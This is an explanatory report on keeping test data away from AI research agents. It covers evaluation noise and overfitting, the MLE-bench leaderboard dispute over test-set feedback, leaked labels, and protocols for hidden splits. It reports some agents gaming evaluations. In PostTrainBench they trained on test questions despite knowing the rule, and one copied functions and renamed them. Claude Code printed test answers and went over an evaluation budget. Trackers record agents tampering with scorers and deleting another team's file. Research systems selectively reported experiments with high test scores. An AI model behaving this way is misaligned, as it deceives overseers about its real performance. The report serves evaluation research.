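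The remaining differences still look like overfitting. The same script scored every version of the program, so inconsistent scoring can't explain them. The held-out recordings also don't seem to have been harder than the training recordings. In three runs with Cursor, another coding agent, the held-out score was better than the training score every time (0.305 against 0.388 in the first run, where lower is better). Cursor ran only 5 to 9 experiments per run and improved its training score much less, so it had less opportunity to overfit. These runs used different hardware and didn't fix the language model, so they are only suggestive.

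Overfitting made Codex's training scores far too optimistic, but it didn't make its programs worse than Claude Code's. On the two error rates other than rejection, Codex averaged 0.085 on held-out recordings and Claude Code averaged 0.121. In its two longest runs, Codex reduced its training score to 0.008, about a tenth of its held-out score, and still produced programs that worked well on new recordings. Askarbekuly and colleagues had expected the opposite after the first experiment.

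It isn't clear which change stopped the memorisation, because the researchers made several at once. Hiding the correct answers removed the information that Codex had copied into its programs, and the held-out set made copying pointless. The clean copies dealt with a separate problem from an early attempt, when a Codex run read another run's solution through the project's shared version history. The researchers discarded that run.

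### Conditions that favour each explanation

Noisy evaluation is the more likely cause when each candidate comes with its own scoring code. It is even more likely if the gap is just as large between independent attempts, or shrinks when an outside program rescores the saved candidates on the same examples. Overfitting is the better explanation if one fixed program scored everything correctly and the gap still grew as the search went on. The risk of overfitting is greatest when the agent can see validation labels or correct answers, or when a flexible program has only a few examples to fit.

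Sampling luck can produce a large gap when the validation split is very small, even if the scoring is consistent. When Hu and Tang gave two existing prompt optimisers only 16 validation examples, the validation scores overstated the improvement by as much as 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2. An evaluator would need to score the candidates on more data before blaming either the agent or its scoring code.

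Both explanations could apply to the agents that Toledo and colleagues tested in 2025, which scored their own candidates, often with different splits, and could see all the validation labels. Noise probably caused more of the gap, given AIRA2's results and the large loss among independent attempts. A direct test would change the two conditions separately. In one set of runs, agents would see the labels, but an outside program would score every candidate on a fixed split. In another, the labels would be hidden, but the split and scoring rule would vary between candidates. If the first set kept improving and the second got stuck, noise would be the main cause. The opposite result would point to overfitting.

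## What happens when test scores reach the agent?

An agent that sees its test scores can use them, like validation scores, to choose which candidates to keep and build on. The test split then becomes a second validation split, and the run has no held-out data left. Test-set feedback is any arrangement that passes test scores, or anything derived from them, to the agent or its search program during a run.

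Selection by test score can rarely be detected from the results alone. In a normal run, a validation score far above the test score is a sign that selection has inflated the validation score. If the winner is chosen by test score, the selection score and the reported score are the same number, so there is no gap to notice. In the earlier example of 100 unequal candidates, choosing by test score instead of validation score raises the reported result from 83.2% to 86.4%, although the submitted candidate is no better.

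Some of the benefit can be real, because the agent has more data to choose with. Only fresh data could show how much.

### How much different kinds of feedback reveal

Suppose again that the agent tries 100 candidates and the test split has 500 examples. Accuracy on 500 examples can take 501 values, so each score carries up to about nine bits of information. An agent that gets its test score after every attempt therefore receives up to about 900 bits that it can use to write later candidates.

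A program that only stops the run at the first medal reveals much less. Every result before the last is "no medal", so the agent writes the same candidates in the same order as it would without feedback. The test labels determine only where the list ends, which conveys less than seven bits of information over the whole run. Picking the best of three finished runs by test score uses less than two bits, and happens after the search is over.

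The earlier formula for candidates fixed in advance shows what this does to the reliability of the final score, if k counts every candidate the feedback could have led to:

| Test-set feedback | Information revealed | 95% margin on the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Score after each of 100 attempts | Up to about 900 bits | 79 points |
| Stop at the first medal, up to 100 attempts | Under 7 bits | 9.1 points |
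| Choice among three finished runs | Under 2 bits | 6.9 points |
| None | 0 bits | 6.1 points |

As before, the actual errors would normally be much smaller than these margins.

A weak signal can still have a large effect on the medal rate. If a run stops at its first medal and submits that candidate, it wins a medal whenever any of its candidates would have won one, which is the same medal rate as oracle selection from the same list. Suppose each of 20 candidates has a 5% chance of passing the bronze threshold by luck. An agent that submits one without seeing test results wins a medal 5% of the time. An agent that stops at the first medal wins one 64% of the time if the luck is independent, and less often if the candidates are similar.

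Feedback can also accumulate across developers. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes repeated score reports on a fixed test set as a slow leak of information about the set, even if the organisers never release the data. Its example is ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems that solve abstract puzzles. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. If every entry had a true success rate of 50% and the results were independent, the best entry would score about 69% by chance. This is a worst case, because real entries have a lot in common.

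### The dispute over the MLE-bench leaderboard

MLE-bench isn't supposed to give agents any test-set feedback, and its official validity check returns no score. But developers run the benchmark on their own machines, where they have the test labels and the grading code, so whether an agent gets test-set feedback depends on how each team sets up its agent.

In February 2026, hundredwz submitted an entry for LoongFlow, a Baidu team's agent that had won medals in 62.7% of runs (*Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, 2026). In every round, LoongFlow's evaluator scored the agent's predictions against the true test answers, and the search used that score to decide which candidates to develop. Another GitHub user, AtrixTang, read the code and objected that this measures "search efficiency over a leaked answer key", not generalisation, and that no Kaggle competitor could work this way.

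AtrixTang also argued, incorrectly, that the method removes any possibility of overfitting, because the search discards changes that do badly on the test set. The search can still overfit to the test split, and there are no other data to reveal it.

A third user, JunnHuo, replied that many teams publish only their scores, so nobody can tell whether their agents do the same. JunnHuo suggested marking which entries have public code and which avoid test-set feedback. AtrixTang answered that disclosing a practice doesn't make it valid, and asked for a separate "Oracle / Skyline" table. A maintainer pointed out that the rules didn't require source code, and accepted the entry on 20 February.

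The maintainers also accepted Disarray, whose 77.8% was the highest result on the leaderboard. Its team had reported using test-set feedback but published neither code nor a paper, so outsiders can't check what kind of feedback it was. The maintainers first kept both entries in the main table, marked in a column for known leakage, and then moved them to a separate table of additional submissions.

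#### The audit of published code

In the second half of March, another user posted an audit of the leaderboard as issue 138 on the benchmark's GitHub page. Its author had gone through all the published code and technical reports they could find, and concluded that at least two agents still in the main table also used test-set feedback:

| Entry | Medal rate | Use of test results, according to the audit | Table after the separation |
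|---|---|---|---|
| Disarray | 77.8% | Reported by its own team, no code to check | Separate |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 (also called FM-Agent) | 64.4% | Test score and medals steer the search | Main |
| LoongFlow | 62.7% | Test score steers the search | Separate |
| KAPSO | 50.7% | A medal stops the run | Main |

KAPSO's developers say in their paper that a run stops early once it earns any medal. According to the audit, the program receives the full grading result for every valid submission but uses only the medal.

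Famou-Agent is the more serious case. The audit found a single MLE-bench evaluator in its public code, which graded candidates on the test labels and ranked them by their test score plus a bonus for each medal level. The audit found no way of scoring candidates on validation data in any of the project's 86 recorded changes. Three leaderboard entries linked to this code, including the one then ranked first in the main table, with 64.4%.

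The Famou-Agent team said that its agent used "feedback solely from an independently partitioned validation set". According to the audit, the contents of the code repository disappeared on 15 March, after people began raising concerns about test-set feedback, and the team had published no new code to support its statement.

After the audit, BenMyoung said in *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results* that the linked code belongs to version 1 of the agent, not the version 2.0 that the team submitted. BenMyoung represented a competing entry, but if the claim is correct, we can't tell from the code what version 2.0 did. The audit is strong evidence that one published version used test scores, but weaker evidence about the two higher results.

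The audit's author counted 28 entries in the main table after the separation. Of these, 15 had a complete public implementation, 8 had partial material, and 5 had neither code nor a report. (In the audit's own table, only two entries have neither.) The same table gives a verdict on test-set feedback for each of the 28:

- 15 avoided it, judging by their code;
- 6 avoided it, judging only by their papers;
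- 4 used it, namely KAPSO and the three Famou-Agent entries;
- 3 were impossible to check.

#### One table or two

AtrixTang proposed a separate table for scores obtained with test-set feedback, arguing that they measure something different. The audit's author instead wanted a single table with extra columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test-set feedback.

The author argued that a separation can't be enforced without auditing every entry, and that it puts honest teams at a disadvantage. Disarray's team disclosed its use of feedback and lost its place in the main table, while the maintainers assumed that teams that disclosed nothing had followed the rules.

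The author also argued that the main table was never a fair comparison. Time limits ranged from 12 to 36 hours, and the author estimated that the best-equipped agent had up to seven times as much computing power as the worst-equipped. Some agents searched the web for winning solutions during the run. Without controlled experiments, the author saw no reason to think that test-set feedback matters more than hardware.

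The 2025 experiments by Toledo and colleagues suggest that hardware can matter about as much as test scores. Using test scores throughout the search raised the medal rate by 9 to 17 points, and a better computing environment raised it by about 11 for AIDE. But the improvement from training a model on a faster GPU will carry over to new data, while part of the gain from test scores is luck and will not.

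This is a reason to put entries known to use test-set feedback in a separate table. The extra columns would still help with the other entries, especially if they marked unverifiable ones as unknown instead of clean.

#### After the audit

A disclosure column can be hard to fill in even when a team answers questions. BenMyoung submitted CobraAgent, an agent from the company Dalpha, and said the agent chose its submissions by cross-validation alone. A reader of the published code noticed that CobraAgent checked submissions with the full grading command, which also calculates scores and medals, instead of the official validity check. BenMyoung replied that the agent ran this check from fewer than 5 to more than 20 times per run and saw only whether a file was valid. The reader couldn't confirm this because the code that handled the command's output isn't public.

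BenMyoung also said that the logged output had been useful for debugging early in development. If the developers saw test scores there, the scores could have influenced the agent's design even if the agent never received them.

These doubts also apply to papers that borrow leaderboard results. *AIRA2* uses FM-Agent 2.0 as a baseline, which had a mean percentile rank of 69.6 after 24 hours. AIRA2 reached 71.8 with the same language model, though it had eight GPUs and FM-Agent had one. If test scores did guide FM-Agent, its result is probably too high and AIRA2's real lead is larger than 2.2 points. The strongest baseline in the paper is CobraAgent, at 72.7, but the maintainers had still not approved its entry in late April.

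By then, in a note dated 24 April 2026, the maintainers had paused new submissions while they worked on new criteria. In May, warlockee (2026) submitted an entry anyway, *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, to put the results on record. The entry includes a new disclosure statement that the agent received no signals from the held-out test set during its runs. It also describes Disarray as disqualified for test-set feedback and listed in the additional table.

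The disclosure statement covers only what the agent sees. Orze's result of 20 medals in 22 competitions leaves out MLE-bench Lite's taxi-fare competition, where Orze won no medal, and includes an easier introductory competition that isn't part of MLE-bench Lite. The entry attributes the missing medal to a fault in the grading code. On the official list, the result would be 19 out of 22, or 86.4% instead of 90.9%. Leaving out a task after seeing its grade is also a choice based on test results, even if a person makes it rather than the agent.

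Some researchers now avoid the public leaderboard. In August, Li and colleagues ran Praxist and its competitors on the same hardware with the same grader. They declined to compare the results with the leaderboard's because its entries follow different conventions.

### Task files that reveal the answers

Test labels can also reach an agent without any scores. MLE-bench's maintainers list four competitions in which the files given to the agent reveal test labels. They say that a perfect or nearly perfect score is trivial to get in three of them, and that one should be dropped. Using the leaked labels to win medals in all four would add 5.3 points to an agent's medal rate on the full benchmark. Only one of the four is in the Lite version, where a medal would add 4.5 points.

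An agent can benefit from leaked answers without looking for them. If information that reveals the answers appears in both the training and the test data, an ordinary model will learn to use it like any other feature. The validation score rises along with the test score, so comparing them won't expose the problem. A surprisingly good result may be the agent's only reason to suspect anything.

The maintainers also list a subtler fault in a speech recognition task, where the same speakers can appear in both the training and test data, although they shouldn't. No labels leak, but the test score no longer measures how well a model recognizes speech from new speakers.

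The maintainers have postponed the repairs until version 2 of the benchmark because changing the tasks now would make existing results incomparable with new ones. Until then, the leaderboard's column for known leakage relies on developers to report that their agents used leaked labels.

### Agents that train on the evaluation data

Some benchmarks give agents test scores on purpose. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can turn a raw language model into a useful one. The agent receives a small model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one GPU. It may use almost any method, but it may not train on the benchmark's test data or submit a different model. It also receives a program that scores its model on the test set (*BAITBENCH*, 2026).

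In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a model to write short computer programs, and the model scored 28.7% on 150 test problems. The agent trained it again, the score rose to 37.3%, and the agent submitted that version. The test set influenced the search and probably the final choice, although Rank and colleagues call it held-out.

The resulting selection bias is probably modest on the larger benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight or more versions of its training script per task. If eight versions all had a true accuracy of 25%, the best would score about 3 points too high by chance on the 448 science questions of the GPQA benchmark, where the agent's average gain was 17 points. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with only 30 questions, the agent's average gain was 3.3 points, the same as one extra correct answer, so luck could explain much more of the gain.

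Training on the test questions is a more serious problem. Rank and colleagues used a language model to inspect the code and data of each run, and gave flagged runs the untrained model's score. In an extended set of runs, it raised 23 contamination flags against five different agents, in four forms:

- using the benchmark's questions directly as training data;
- copying test questions into a script as supposedly new examples;
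- studying which test questions the model got wrong and writing training examples to match;
- training on a public dataset that contained problems derived from the benchmark.

The third form resembles the legitimate practice of studying mistakes on validation data and collecting more examples of that kind. It is contamination because the mistakes studied come from the test set instead.

Some of the contamination may have been accidental. One benchmark of how models call software functions is available online with its evaluation data in a subset labelled "train". GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice that this was evaluation data, and broke the rule with three of the four base models. Other cases look deliberate. Claude Opus 4.6 once copied functions and changed only their names, by adding a suffix.

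All the agents showed that they knew the rule against training on test data, so telling an agent about a rule isn't enough to make it comply. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs, and the highest average score, 23.2%. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding such shortcuts. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags, while MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 were flagged despite scoring only about 10%. The pattern could just as well reflect differences in how companies train their models. The model that inspects the runs can also miss violations or flag runs that broke no rule.

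Newer agents still differ widely in how often they take shortcuts. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

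These rates cover more than test-data misuse. Faisal reports that the 25 scenarios also include tampering with a scoring program and crossing boundaries in other ways, such as deleting another team's file to free up disk space. An agent with a low overall rate could still misuse test data at a higher rate than that, or not at all.

### Systems that report their best test results

An agent can train its models properly and still misuse the test set when it decides what to report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out a research project from the first idea to the finished paper. The task was invented for the study so that the underlying language models couldn't have seen it before. A model has to decide whether a sequence of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule.

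To find out whether the systems used test data in training, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. With 20% of the labels wrong, even a model that applies the hidden rule perfectly should score only about 80%. A score clearly above that would mean the model had received information about the flipped labels. The researchers also gave the systems a reason to cheat by presenting this ceiling as the best result so far. Neither system used the test data in training, but both sometimes made up their own datasets or used only part of the data provided without saying so in their papers.

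The problem appeared at the reporting stage, where each system uses an internal reward to choose which experiments go into the paper. In both systems, this reward had access to test results and favoured experiments with high test scores, even when their training or validation results were poor.

A method with a poor validation score and an excellent test score is likely to have been lucky on the test set. Suppose a method scores 78% on validation data and 84% on test data, and the system reports it because of the 84%. If nothing in the search depended on the validation score, the 78% is now the fairer estimate, because the system selected the method by its test score. A reader of the paper would assume that the 84% is fairer.

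The reader would also have trouble detecting this. Luo and colleagues had a language model check the systems' work for such problems. Given only the finished paper, it classified 51% of cases correctly, about the same as chance. Adding the logs and code raised its accuracy to 74%. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated research.

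## How is the final evaluation kept separate from what the agent sees?

The easiest way to protect test data is to tell the agent not to use them, but agents often break this rule, as some did in PostTrainBench. It is more reliable for the evaluator to decide what to hold out, fix the splits, put the test labels where the agent can't reach them, control access to validation scores, and score one frozen submission.

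### Decide what to hold out

The right data to hold out depend on the claim the evaluator wants to make. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, found that many agent benchmarks had inadequate held-out sets and some had none. They distinguish four levels of generality an agent might aim for, and argue that each level needs a different kind of held-out data. For research agents, the idea works out roughly like this:

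| Claim | What to hold out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The solution works on more data of the same kind | Examples from the same source | More leaf photographs from the same farms |
| The solution still works when conditions change | Examples from different conditions | Leaf photographs from another region or year |
| The agent is good at this kind of task | Whole tasks | Image contests that nobody used to develop the agent |
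| The agent is good at research in general | Whole domains | Weather forecasting, for an agent developed on images and text |

Broader claims take longer to test. A dataset may contain thousands of spare examples, but every held-out task needs its own agent runs, which can take a day each.

Held-out examples from one benchmark can't show that an improvement carries over to another. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, had language models improve an agent's harness on one benchmark and then continue on a second. In all six settings, the first stage raised the score on the first benchmark's held-out tasks by 2.75 to 6.41 points. In one text-classification setting, however, the improved harness scored 72.9% on eight new datasets, while the original scored 75.7%. Luck may explain part of this small difference, but the new datasets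 show no sign of the earlier improvement.

Ursekar and colleagues report a larger drop in one of VeRO's case studies. An optimised agent answered five more of the 87 GAIA questions correctly, but eight fewer of 45 simple factual questions. The optimiser had added a multi-step checking tool, which hurt performance on questions that needed only a quick lookup.

Evaluators now have to protect held-out test data from agents as well as developers. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues warned that developers could take shortcuts, even unintentionally, and agents now run long searches of their own. *VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares nine benchmarks for agents that improve AI systems. By its assessment, four keep the final test inaccessible during development, four don't, and one offers only partial or poorly documented protection.

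### Fix the splits before any run

An evaluator who chooses a split after seeing some scores can favour one agent without meaning to, so the splits and the rule for picking the winner should be final before the first run. Ursekar and colleagues fixed their splits with a random seed and published them with the code. Before starting any optimisation, they also narrowed one set of factual questions to 171 that three language models had all answered wrongly.

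*MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses separate training, validation and test sets for an agent that rewrites its own written instructions. The system takes the agent's worst result on a training batch, diagnoses the mistake and proposes several edits. A new version can become the starting point for further edits only if it beats the version it came from on a validation batch. The system also uses the average validation gain to revise its method of making edits, so validation scores influence the search in two ways. The reported accuracy comes from the held-out test set.

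Random splitting isn't enough if the examples are related. All recordings of one speaker should go into the same split, as should near-identical photographs. Yu and colleagues faced a similar overlap because their second engineering benchmark contains problems derived from the first. They gave no credit for these problems but still counted them in the total. This prevents an agent from benefiting from familiar problems, but it lowers every score. Removing the problems before the runs would avoid lowering the scores.

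Setting aside test examples leaves fewer for training and choosing the model. A fixed split can also, by chance, put unusually hard examples on one side. If the evaluator knows in advance which examples are hard, splitting the easy and hard ones separately reduces this risk.

### Keep the test outside the agent's environment

An agent that can open the test labels may do so by accident. The evaluator should store the labels outside the agent's container and score the predictions in a separate process that the agent can't change. If the agent submits a program instead of predictions, the evaluator should run it in a container that has only the test inputs and score its output in another, so that the program can't read the labels.

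This takes more engineering and makes failures harder to diagnose, because when a submission fails on the test inputs, the evaluator can't simply show the agent the input that caused it.

#### VeRO's access controls

VeRO puts several barriers between the optimiser, which is the agent making improvements, and the evaluation:

- A dataset viewer shows examples only from the permitted splits.
- File rules keep the optimiser away from the tests, the correct answers and the scoring code.
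- The optimiser has to request each evaluation from a separate program. The request names a saved version of the target agent and the examples to run. The program runs that version, stores the result and deducts one evaluation from the budget. When the budget is used up, it refuses further requests.
- Every change to a file automatically creates a saved version, so Ursekar and colleagues can reconstruct the whole search afterwards.

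On tasks with a test split, VeRO scores only the starting version and the version with the best selection score on the test data.

These controls don't cover the internet. VeRO's own coding agent can search the web, and Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge that an optimiser could find the answers in a public copy of a benchmark and write them into the target agent's code.

#### A run without the controls

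To test whether written rules were enough, Ursekar and colleagues gave Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, unrestricted access to the GPQA project. The instructions prohibited looking at individual test questions or changing the evaluation code, and limited the agent to eight evaluations on the training data, but nothing enforced these rules. Another language model, GPT-5.4, checked all 258 of the agent's messages and flagged ten violations.

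Four flags were for exposing test data. While waiting for an evaluation to finish, the agent printed the first test question and its correct answer to check the dataset's structure. It later printed more test questions. The other six were for exceeding the budget. The agent counted nine evaluations on the training data but decided this was within the limit of eight if it treated a repeated version as shared.

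The count of ten overstates how much went wrong. Two of the exposed-data flags refer to a single event, the command and its output, and all six budget flags refer to the same extra evaluation. Also, seeing a few of the 100 answers could directly raise the score by only a few points.

The checker may have missed a more important problem, because its rules allowed the agent to see total scores on the test set. After one revised version scored 62% on the test questions, the agent decided to score another to see whether it was better. The instructions were partly responsible, because they limited evaluation to training and validation data but also required a baseline run on the test split, and this task had no validation split.

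The run shows that an agent can expose test data during routine work, with no apparent intention to cheat. Blocking access to the file would have prevented this. One run can't show how often agents break such rules, and Ursekar and colleagues don't estimate the effect on the final score.

### Limit and log validation requests

A limit on validation requests gives competing agents the same number of chances to get a lucky score. It reduces selection bias only modestly, but the one-bit guarantee described earlier requires a limit set in advance. The limit may also force an agent to stop while it is still making real progress.

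Peng and colleagues do not limit the number of requests. Evaluation time counts towards a total of 16 or 24 hours per task, so an agent has to weigh another validation score against more training. This is closer to how a human researcher works, but an agent with a faster solution has time for more validation scores.

The evaluator also has to decide how much to reveal in response to each request. Hidden Consistent Evaluation returns only a score. VeRO and VibeTraining-Bench also return a record of what the target agent did on each validation task, because an optimiser can fix a fault much more easily if it can see the resulting mistake. The extra detail also makes it easier to overfit to the validation tasks, so a separate test matters more.

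The log should record which version the agent submitted, which examples it ran on and what score came back. In VibeTraining-Bench, the agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro got two validation results on a software task, 9 out of 30 (30%) and then 23 out of 60 (38%). Both results came from the same system on different subsets of the tasks, but without the log, a reader could easily mistake the second for progress. The evaluator should also save every version to measure the selection loss later.

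### Freeze the submission and score it once

When the search ends, the agent or a fixed rule picks one candidate, and the evaluator saves an unchangeable copy. The copy should include the exact versions of any software it depends on, since an update could change the result. VeRO does this with a file that lists every dependency. The evaluator then scores the copy on the test split, and the agent cannot revise it.

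Scoring once means scoring only one submission, but that submission may be run several times. Because language models' outputs are partly random, Yu and colleagues run each held-out task five times and average the results. Repeated runs are fair as long as they don't report only the best one.

Evaluators also need to settle the rules for failures before scoring. Peng and colleagues give zero for a timeout or a crash, and Yu and colleagues count a coding attempt as zero even if the infrastructure caused the failure. Such rules can lower a score through no fault of the agent. But if evaluators decide case by case which failed runs to repeat or exclude, they can influence the result after seeing it. This happened when one leaderboard entry left out a task in which its agent had won no medal.

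The main drawback of scoring an agent on the test set only once is that a developer who improves the agent after a disappointing score needs new test data to measure the improvement.

### How current benchmarks hide their tests

VibeTraining-Bench gives an agent a small language model, training data, training code and, on two of its five tasks, a harness that it can edit. The agent has to turn these into a better system for solving problems such as software repairs. Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026), in *AIRS-Bench*, have the agent write solutions to research tasks from scratch. Both benchmarks keep test scores from the agent, as do VeRO and the memory study by Yu and colleagues, but they differ in where the validation data come from and how often they score the test:

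| Benchmark or study | Validation data | Protection of the test answers | Test scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeRO | Supplied, except on GPQA | File rules and a restricted dataset viewer | Starting version and chosen version |
| VibeTraining-Bench | Supplied, sometimes from a different benchmark | Separate container, no internet access | Chosen system, once |
| AIRS-Bench | The agent makes its own | Labels removed from the agent's copy, separate container for scoring | Every solution or only the final one, depending on the agent program |
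| Memory study | Half of the tasks, also used to find mistakes | Optimising agents receive nothing from the held-out half | Every round |

#### Validating on a different benchmark

VibeTraining-Bench uses different benchmarks for validation and testing. For terminal tasks, it validates on OpenThoughts-TBLite and tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It uses ToolGym and Toolathlon in the same way for tasks that involve many software tools, and the 2025 and 2026 AIME contests for mathematics. The whole test benchmark therefore remains available for the final score, and an agent that memorises the validation tasks gains little. But the agent can choose well only if the same improvements raise scores on both benchmarks.

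For software repair, the benchmark instead divides the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified at random, with 150 for validation and 350 for testing. The results for the systems that the agents submitted allow a comparison of the two approaches:

| Model behind the research agent | Terminal tasks, validation | Terminal tasks, test | Software repair, validation | Software repair, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
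| GPT-6 Astra | 26% | 13.5% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 22.4% | 42.0% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24% | 13.5% | 38.3% (60 tasks) | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 8.9% | 31.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 18% | 17.9% | 39.3% | 48.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 16% | 10.1% | 34.7% | 40.6% |

On terminal tasks, three agents all scored 24% on validation, but their test scores ranged from 8.9% to 22.4%, and the lowest was no better than the initial system's. In software repair, the validation scores ranked the agents in nearly the same order as the test scores. Among the five agents that validated on all 150 tasks, only GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.2 swapped places.

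The different benchmark may not be the only reason for this. The terminal validation set has just 50 tasks, so a score of 24% has a standard error of about 6 points. A larger validation set from the same source might have predicted the test results better.

Averaging validation and test scores can also be misleading for the software tasks. Every agent scored higher on the test tasks, by 6 to 12 points among the five that used the full validation set. Selection bias would have raised validation scores relative to test scores, so the 150 validation tasks were probably harder, even though the split was random.

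Peng and colleagues prohibit training on the validation tasks or on the records of attempts at them. An agent that broke this rule would mostly distort its own validation scores, because the reported score comes from other tasks. The agents also have no internet access during the run. This blocks one route to the test answers, but it also prevents an agent from looking up useful methods or datasets, as a human researcher would.

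#### Hidden labels with internet access

AIRS-Bench gives the agent a copy of each test set without labels and gives the scoring program a copy with them. It also removes training columns that could hint at the answers. The agent can read the scoring code, so it knows exactly how the metric works. In one of the two agent programs that Lupidi and colleagues used, the agent can submit as often as it likes but learns only whether each submission was valid.

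The agent still has to write its own validation code, which risks the bugs and inconsistent scores described earlier. It can also find the public datasets on the internet, as AIRA2 did when it built its lookup table of answers. Hiding the labels in the container can't prevent this, so an evaluator who allows internet access has to inspect suspiciously good solutions.

#### Recording test scores during the search

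Yu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark into two roughly equal halves. The agents that propose and select changes receive scores and records from only one half. The program also scores the current harness on the other half after every round, but doesn't give the agents the results. The researchers can therefore plot held-out performance over ten rounds without affecting the search.

A plot like this tempts researchers to report the best round. Yu and colleagues instead report the harness that remains after the last round, even if an earlier one scored higher. The recorded scores can still influence later results if researchers use them to redesign the method.

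The held-out halves are also small in some domains, with 33 coding tasks and 23 engineering tasks. Running each coding task five times gives 165 results, but these are less informative than results on 165 different tasks. For a score of 20%, the standard error is about 3 points if all tasks are equally hard and about 7 points if the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others.

To check their main result, Yu and colleagues repeated the coding experiment from ten independently improved harnesses. Continuing with a record of earlier changes, rather than without one, raised the held-out score by an average of 2.36 points (95% interval 1.05 to 3.68). The ten comparisons apparently all used the same 33 tasks, so the interval covers variation between searches but not variation across coding tasks.

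### How large should the test set be?

Suppose a solution gets 70% of 400 test examples right. The standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3/400) = 0.023,

or 2.3 points. A 95% interval is about 1.96 times as wide on each side, which gives 70% ± 4.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples:

| Test examples | 95% margin at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 points |
| 400 | ±4.5 points |
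| 1,600 | ±2.2 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points |

Comparing two solutions on the same examples is more precise than these margins suggest, because the difference in their scores depends only on the examples that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If two solutions of similar accuracy differ in this way on 40 of the 400 examples, the margin on the difference is about 3.1 points. If each solution were tested on a separate set of 400 examples, the margin would be more than 6 points. To calculate the smaller margin, evaluators need to keep each solution's result on every example, not just its total.

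A large test set is not always the best use of scarce data. For one customer-service benchmark, VibeTraining-Bench uses 35 tasks for validation and 340 for testing. At a score of 50%, the standard error is about 8.5 points on the validation tasks and 2.7 on the test tasks. The final score is therefore fairly precise, but the agent has little information for choosing which system to submit. Moving 100 tasks from the test set to the validation set would reduce the standard error on validation to about 4.3 points and raise it on the test only to about 3.2.

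### Hard cases

#### Too few examples to split

With 300 labelled examples, an evaluator might use 200 for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. At 70% accuracy, the margin on the test score would be almost 13 points. Nested cross-validation makes better use of the data by testing on every example once:

1. Divide the 300 examples into five parts of 60.
2. Set one part aside and give the agent the other 240. The agent carries out its whole search on these, using ordinary cross-validation to compare candidates.
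3. Freeze the agent's chosen solution and score it on the 60 examples.
4. Repeat this with each of the other parts set aside, then combine the five results.

The combined score covers all 300 examples, which reduces the margin to roughly 5 points. That figure is approximate because the five searches share much of their training data. The agent must start each search without files or memories from the others, since the test examples in one search are training examples in the next.

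The main drawback is computing time. If one search takes 24 hours, the whole procedure takes 120. It also produces five different solutions, so the combined score measures how well the agent tends to do with this amount of data rather than how good any one solution is. Someone who needs a single solution would run the agent once more on all 300 examples and use the combined score to estimate that solution's quality.

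A simple split is better when a dataset is large enough, or when the evaluator has to judge one particular submission. Kapoor and colleagues needed only 300 questions to compare ways of tuning a question-answering agent. For two of these methods, they drew examples for the agent's instructions from 50 questions, used another 50 to choose between versions, and measured the result on the remaining 200.

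#### Withheld test labels

When a benchmark's organisers keep the test labels private, an evaluator can submit the frozen solution to their server. Others can then compare the result directly with their own, provided the evaluator doesn't use the server to choose between versions. However, the organisers may be slow to respond or may stop running the server.

The alternative is to make a new test split from the public labelled data. Chan and colleagues did this for many of the competitions in MLE-bench, and the successor to VeRO did it for GAIA. Scores on the new split are not directly comparable with scores on the official test, and the agent has fewer examples to learn from. A new split also doesn't help if the language model has already been trained on the public labels.

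#### Test sets that many papers have used

A test set can become less reliable even if every team scores only one submission. Researchers read each other's results and build on the methods that scored best, so the test set gradually influences which methods they keep using. The Kaggle and image-recognition studies described earlier suggest that this does less harm than one might expect, but agents can try and copy methods much faster than people.

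One remedy is to replace the test set regularly. Contests such as AIME produce new questions every year, but these also stop being new once they appear in training data. To keep older results comparable, someone has to rerun the earlier agents on the new questions.

If a program can generate the tasks, evaluators can create new ones at any time. One contest on AIcrowd, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, re-scores selected entries on newly generated instances, so an entry that did well because it suited the old instances loses that advantage.

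Scores on new examples can also be biased upward if they are used to pick the winner. In the earlier example, 100 entries each have a true accuracy of 80% and are scored on 500 examples, and the best one scores about 84.5% on average. If the organisers re-score only that entry on 500 new examples, its expected score drops to its true accuracy of 80%. If they re-score the top ten and report the best new score, the expected result is about 82.8%. They would need a third set of examples to get an unbiased estimate for the winner.

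Generated tasks share whatever patterns the generator produces. An agent can learn these patterns and do well on every newly generated set without being able to solve similar problems from other sources.

### Reporting a mixed suite

A suite that mixes splits can still produce useful results if readers can see what each score means. The report should state, for every task, which data guided the search, which data chose the winner and which data produced the score. The following example shows a completed table for an imaginary suite, with the number of examples in brackets:

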